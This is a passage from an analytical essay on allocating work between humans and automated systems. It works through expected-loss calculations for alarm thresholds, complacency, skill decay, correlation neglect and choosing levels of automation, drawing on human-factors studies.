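| Either can trigger a response | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.015 | 0.0110 |
| Human must confirm the alarm | 21.6% | 0.001% | 0.216 | 0.0022 |

If either the human or the automation can respond alone, the pair misses a failure only when both miss it, which happens in 0.4% of cases (20% of 2%). If the human must confirm the automation's alarm, both have to detect a failure before the pair responds, but the pair also responds to a false alarm only when both mistake normal operation for a failure.

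With these error rates, confirmation has the lowest loss when S_F is less than about 51 times S_N, and letting either the human or the machine respond has the lowest loss when S_F is more than about 62 times S_N. The machine alone is best only in the narrow range between these ratios, and the human alone is never best.

These figures keep the machine's threshold fixed, which understates how well the machine could do alone. At 10 to 1, engineers could set a stricter threshold, so that the machine missed about 13% of failures and raised false alarms in only 0.06% of normal cases. If the evidence follows the bell curves assumed earlier, the machine alone would lose about 0.0019 per case, which is less than the confirming pair would lose.

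The best threshold also depends on whether the machine works alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person who checks the alarms of an automatic monitor, where both observe noisy, partly correlated signals. They showed that the pair does not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the monitor the best detection and false alarm rates by itself.

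In the worked example, at 1,000 to 1, the best threshold for the machine alone gives it miss and false alarm rates of about 1.4% each. The loss is 0.029 for the machine alone and 0.018 if the human can also trigger a response. A stricter threshold raises the machine's miss rate to 3.4% and lowers its false alarm rate to 0.5%. This increases the loss for the machine alone to 0.039 but reduces the pair's loss to 0.013. Because the human catches most of the failures the machine misses, the benefit of fewer false alarms outweighs the harm of the machine's extra misses.

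When the human must confirm each alarm, the best threshold moves in the opposite direction, because the human can filter out false alarms. At 10 to 1, the calculated optimum is a machine that misses almost nothing and raises a false alarm in about 4% of normal cases. Only about one alarm in 44 would then be true, and the calculation assumes that the human would check each one as carefully as before.

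### When most alarms are false

Even at the machine's original threshold, only about 9% of its alarms are true, because it raises 9,990 false alarms for every 980 failures it detects.

Even very good detectors can give mostly false alarms when the events they detect are rare. Parasuraman and Hancock, in the Scerbo and Mouloua volume, consider a collision warning for cars that detects more than 99% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of other events. About one alarm in six is true if one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, and about one in 50 if one event in 10,000 is. They recommend that designers first set a maximum false alarm rate and then make the threshold strict enough for a chosen share of alarms to be true. But for the same detector, making 80% of alarms true when one event in 1,000 is an impending collision would raise the miss rate from under 1% to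 about 7%.

People respond slowly to alarms that are usually false. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) rewarded participants for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. When the proportion of true warnings was middling to low, their response times fell into a fast group and a slow group. Their strategies were close to optimal for the rewards, so more effort or discipline would not have helped them. They had good reason to continue tracking when an alarm was probably false.

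The human's miss rate may therefore rise once the machine starts raising alarms. At 10 to 1, the confirming pair loses its advantage over the human alone if slow or missing responses raise the human's miss rate from 20% to about 28%. Testing the human and the machine separately would not reveal this increase.

Some evidence favours alarm systems that give more false alarms than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, while systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. But this is little reason to expect people to tolerate the machine in the worked example, which gives about 500 false alarms for every miss.

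### Counting the same evidence twice

The gains from combining agents also depend on their making different mistakes. A pilot and a computer that read the same faulty sensor, for example, may make the same ones. If the pilot misses every failure that the computer misses, letting either respond catches no more failures than the computer would alone. If the computer gives a false alarm whenever the pilot does, requiring confirmation is no better than relying on the pilot alone.

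Overlapping errors can also mislead the person who makes the decision. About 99% of the alarms that the human confirmed would be true if the errors were independent, but only about 44% would be if the human's errors overlapped completely with the machine's in the way just described. Someone who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would be far too confident in a confirmed alarm.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues analyse this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The person and an AI system each average some clues from a common pool of equally informative ones. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate both estimates are but treats them as independent.

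Let τ₀ be the precision (the inverse of the variance) of what is known beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected losses are

Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

Person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term containing λ is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, the AI's advice always helps the person. If it is higher, weak advice does harm, because the person gains little new information and counts much of the old information twice. In both cases, a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than with the person.

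Suppose that τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and that the person already knows 60% of the AI's clues. The person should then ignore an AI with a precision below 0.4. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person with AI advice does best. Above that, the AI alone does best, even though the person still has information that the AI lacks. If the person already knows more than 75% of the AI's clues, the person with advice is never the best option, and the designer should again choose either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate alone.

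The case for leaving the person out holds only if they keep making the mistake. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's advice than the AI does alone. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, designing interfaces that reduce the error, and building AI systems to predict what people miss. In their model, people do not learn from repeated cases, and the model leaves out time pressure and any difference in harm between a miss and a false alarm. It also holds the overlap fixed as the AI improves, which is reasonable only while the AI draws on the same sources. For a takeoff monitor, a second sensor whose readings the pilot cannot see might help more than a better reading of the instruments already in the cockpit.

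## How automation changes the people the rule measures

The human in the worked example misses 20% of failures whether working alone, confirming the machine's alarms or backing it up. The expected-value rule depends on figures like this staying the same whichever arrangement the designer picks. Much of Parasuraman's own research was about how people work differently once a machine takes over part of their job, and it suggests that the miss rate would change with the arrangement.

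### Four kinds of function

Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) builds on a framework from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The framework divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different level.

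For the engine warning, acquisition means collecting sensor readings and selecting which ones reach the pilot. Analysis means working out whether the engine has failed, the decision is whether to stop or go, and the action is braking or continuing. In Inagaki's example of automated acquisition, an aircraft whose engine catches fire during takeoff may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after V1, even though the sensors have detected the fire. The pilot still makes every decision, but without information that the designers judged more distracting than useful.

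After choosing a tentative level of automation for each function, the designer asks how it will affect the person. The Ergonomics paper's four primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), complacency (monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed), and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with other systems.

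The expected-value rule covers reliability and risk, both secondary criteria, and has no term for any of the primary ones. Parasuraman reviewed computational and formal models of how people interact with automation, and wrote that combining qualitative and quantitative approaches was an important need for future research. For the rule, this would mean treating the human's error rates as results of the design.

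### Complacency and the backup

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

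After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the automation with constant reliability was consistently unreliable, so high reliability may not be the whole explanation. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. The problem therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention, and a test with no other tasks would not reveal it.

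The experiment also shows why an average miss rate doesn't fully describe a machine. Two machines could miss the same share of failures over an hour, one steadily and the other in alternating good and bad spells, and the people watching might catch quite different shares of the failures the machines missed.

Complacency matters most to the rule when the human backs up the machine. If complacency raises the human's miss rate from 20% to 60%, the joint miss rate when either can trigger a response rises from 0.4% to 1.2%. With S_F at 1,000 times S_N and the false alarm rates unchanged, the pair's expected loss per case rises from 0.015 to 0.023. The machine alone would lose 0.030, so adding the human still reduces the expected loss, but only by about half as much as before.

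A complacent person may also raise fewer false alarms. Suppose the person looks half as often, so that hits fall from 80% to 40% and false alarms from 0.1% to 0.05%. Adding this person to the machine is still worthwhile once S_F is more than about 62 times S_N, the same break-even ratio as for an attentive person, because the complacent person adds half as many hits and half as many false alarms. A designer who looked only at that ratio would not notice the extra misses.

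The 60% figure applies to failures that the machine has missed. Service records are a slow way to estimate it because, with a 2% miss rate, only one failure in 50 reaches the human backup. The designer would have to stage such failures, with people who have used the machine for a while and have their usual other work to do.

### How people depend on an imperfect aid

The machine's threshold also affects the person. Meyer distinguished compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms tend to weaken compliance, and misses tend to weaken reliance. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this with student pilots who steered with a joystick while watching a traffic display. Each simple on-off alert was wrong for 20 of 80 aircraft,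 with 10 misses and 10 false alerts in one experiment and 4 misses and 16 false alerts in the other. The pilots complied less with the second alert but steered better with it, presumably because they could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent.

A designer who changes the machine's threshold therefore also changes the human's error rates. The earlier calculations of the best threshold for a human-machine pair held the human's rates fixed, so they can only be a starting point.

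People may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe cite Maltz and Shinar (2003) and Wickens and Dixon (2007) for this finding. People do depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but apparently not by enough. Someone who gave the aid's advice its proper weight would not be harmed by it, so the harm comes from depending on it too much.

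The 75% figure doesn't apply directly to rare failures. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, a device that never responds is right 99.9% of the time but useless. The equivalent sensitivity is a better guide. Wickens and Colcombe give it as a separation of 1.35 standard deviations between the two curves. The machine in the worked example is well above that, at about 4.4, but an early prototype or a machine with a degraded sensor might not be.

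### Noticing that the machine has got worse

A machine can also become less reliable without warning. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios, which began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, to show how reliable the aid was (75% or 90%). Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

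The analysis estimates how large a loss of reliability would give a 50% chance of a report by a given trial.

| Trials monitored | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The difference between the two aids is statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials. By then people needed to see a larger loss in the better aid than in the other before they reported it. Tan and colleagues suggest that people expect an aid that was reliable early on to stay reliable, so they dismiss its first extra errors as chance.

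People were more cautious about reporting a failure in the better aid, but they were also better at telling whether it had changed. The fitted model implies that after 100 trials with no loss of reliability, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a failure in the 75% aid and a 9% chance in the 90% aid. With a 5-point loss, the chances of a report were about 68% and 55%. The change was easier to detect in the better aid because a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15, which stands out more than a rise from 25 to 30.

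Operators in service would usually have a harder job than these participants, who knew that the aid might deteriorate and checked every output. In the worked example, with S_F at 60 times S_N, the human becomes the better choice once the machine's miss rate passes 5%. If that rate rose from 2% to 7% without anyone noticing, the machine would miss five more failures in every 100, but it would take about 100,000 cases for 100 failures to occur. The machine could be the wrong choice for a long time before anyone saw enough misses to suspect it.

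### Losing the skill

Complacency can set in within half an hour. Operators lose skill more slowly, but restoring their full attention does not bring it back. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* collects some of the evidence. The closest case is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI that helps find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. If adenomas were equally common in both periods and doctors originally missed 20% of affected patients, they would have missed about 37% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could account for some of the change.

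Casner and colleagues found in simulator tests in 2014 that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a problem for the engine warning, because recognising a real failure is harder than applying the brakes. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in 2016 and found that recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

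Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Although operators also take an annual test, the shift rules ensure time at the controls more than the ability to detect a particular fault without help.

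Loss of skill can make the rule's result depend on what the designer has already done. In the worked example, the human is the better choice when S_F is 40 times S_N. Suppose a company installs the machine anyway, and after some years without practice its staff miss 40% of failures when they work alone. The machine is now better whenever S_F is more than about 24 times S_N, so a new comparison would support keeping it, although it would have supported the human if the staff had stayed in practice.

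### Why the two approaches disagree about high stakes

When the machine misses fewer failures than the human but raises more false alarms, a higher failure stake shifts the expected-value rule towards the machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman also co-wrote the levels framework, published the same year, which favours less automation of decisions when the risk is higher. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favour high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided that the automation is reliable, but they would allow highly automated decisions only where the risk is low. Where the risk is higher, they think the computer should at most suggest a preferred option to the controller, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale.

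An example with invented numbers shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose that under high decision automation, the machine acts by itself and a complacent human catches 40% of the failures it misses. Under low decision automation, the machine advises and the human decides. This more involved human acts in time on 95% of the failures the machine flags and catches 80% of the rest. The joint miss rate then depends on what share of failures the machine actually detects in service.

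| Machine's miss rate | Joint miss rate, machine acts | Joint miss rate, human decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 11.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 8.0% |

The machine should act if it really misses only 2% of failures, but the human should decide if it misses 20% in service, perhaps because many of those failures are of kinds its designers never tested. Higher stakes multiply the difference between the two arrangements, which strengthens the case for whichever misses less, but they do not determine which one that is.

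The stakes do determine whether a difference in safety outweighs the work that automation saves. For the machine that misses 20% of failures, if one case in 1,000 is a failure and false alarms are ignored, leaving the decision to the human prevents 40 misses per million cases. That is worth the extra effort only if S_F is more than 25,000 times the value of that effort per case. This matches the framework's advice to automate low-risk decisions and leave high-risk ones to people, but only if people are much better at catching the machine's failures when they make the decisions, and the machine fails often enough for this to matter.

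Supporters of the framework can point to a pattern that Wickens and Sebok compared in 2016 to felling trees: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. According to a NASA presentation on their argument, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people have lost track of the situation. The presentation also says that making the automation's workings more visible can reduce these problems. If so, a designer could use more automation with less loss of the human's ability to recover, and the table's crossover at about 11% would move higher.

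The framework's advice is weakest when the human has no time to decide. If an engine fails just before V1, even an involved and well-practised pilot may hesitate, so assuming that pilots follow correct advice 95% of the time would be far too generous.

### Keeping human skill in reserve

Two papers from 2026 model parts of what the rule leaves out. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Li Gan and Eric Gan treat the ability to detect errors without help as a stock. It shrinks without practice, and practice and training rebuild it after a delay. An organisation chooses how much to spend on it, knowing that the automated checker will sometimes be unavailable.

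In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the least informative one. But the first organisation does not keep up routine practice. When the checker first fails, staff in the first organisation detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the second. Skills start to recover at once, and the gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

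Skill declines in this model without anyone being complacent. The organisation foresees the loss and accepts it because a better checker leaves less for human skill to add on ordinary days. On average this can be the right choice. Even if detection never recovered during an interruption, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. An organisation that cares about its worst day has to set a separate requirement. In the illustration, if the organisation with the best checker must be able to detect at least half of all errors during any interruption, it pays about 15% more than it would under its cheapest plan.

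Staff can also lower their threshold during an interruption. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, their detection rate at the start rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill. Retraining is too slow to help at that point. If new training takes four periods to take effect and 10% of skill disappears each period, an organisation that needs 1 unit of skill throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units.

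The model assumes that everyone recognises when the checker has stopped working, but participants in the phone-screen experiment often failed to notice when an aid deteriorated slightly. It also assumes that human expertise adds information while the checker works. If people mattered only during interruptions, better performance by the checker while it is working would not by itself reduce the value of their skill. The model does not include deference to a working checker, though the paper proposes tests that would detect it.

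### Choosing a level of automation by expected harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, leave skill aside and ask how much automation to allow. They write the expected loss from a decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a system failure, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm before anyone stops it. The designer adds the costs of automation and of human oversight, and picks the level of automation with the lowest total.

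Suppose that A is the level of automation, oversight costs $10 × (1 − A) per decision, one decision in 1,000 is a failure, and the chance of a failure causing harm is A². If the harm costs $10,000, the expected total cost is lowest at A = 0.5. If it costs $20,000, the best level is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but Srivastava and Sah derive the general result that the best level of automation falls as severity rises.

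This agrees with the levels framework mainly because the model assumes that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation and that only the system's failures can cause harm. Under these assumptions, a person who takes over a decision never makes a new mistake, so more oversight can only reduce harm. The expected-value rule does include a miss rate for the person, and automation may be the safer choice because the machine's miss rate is lower.

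Their main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty software reached the market. They put the automation level at 0.9 and the firm's maximum possible loss at $500 million, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. They calculate that cutting automation to 0.3 would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. But the 98% comes from treating a single loss as an average, and the 15% chance of harm at the lower automation level is an assumption, so the comparison is weak evidence of which remedy would have worked better.

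The middle term could include complacency if someone measured it with real operators at each level of automation. They would also have to repeat the measurement, because operators who stop 85% of failures in their first month may stop a smaller share after a year of seeing hardly any.
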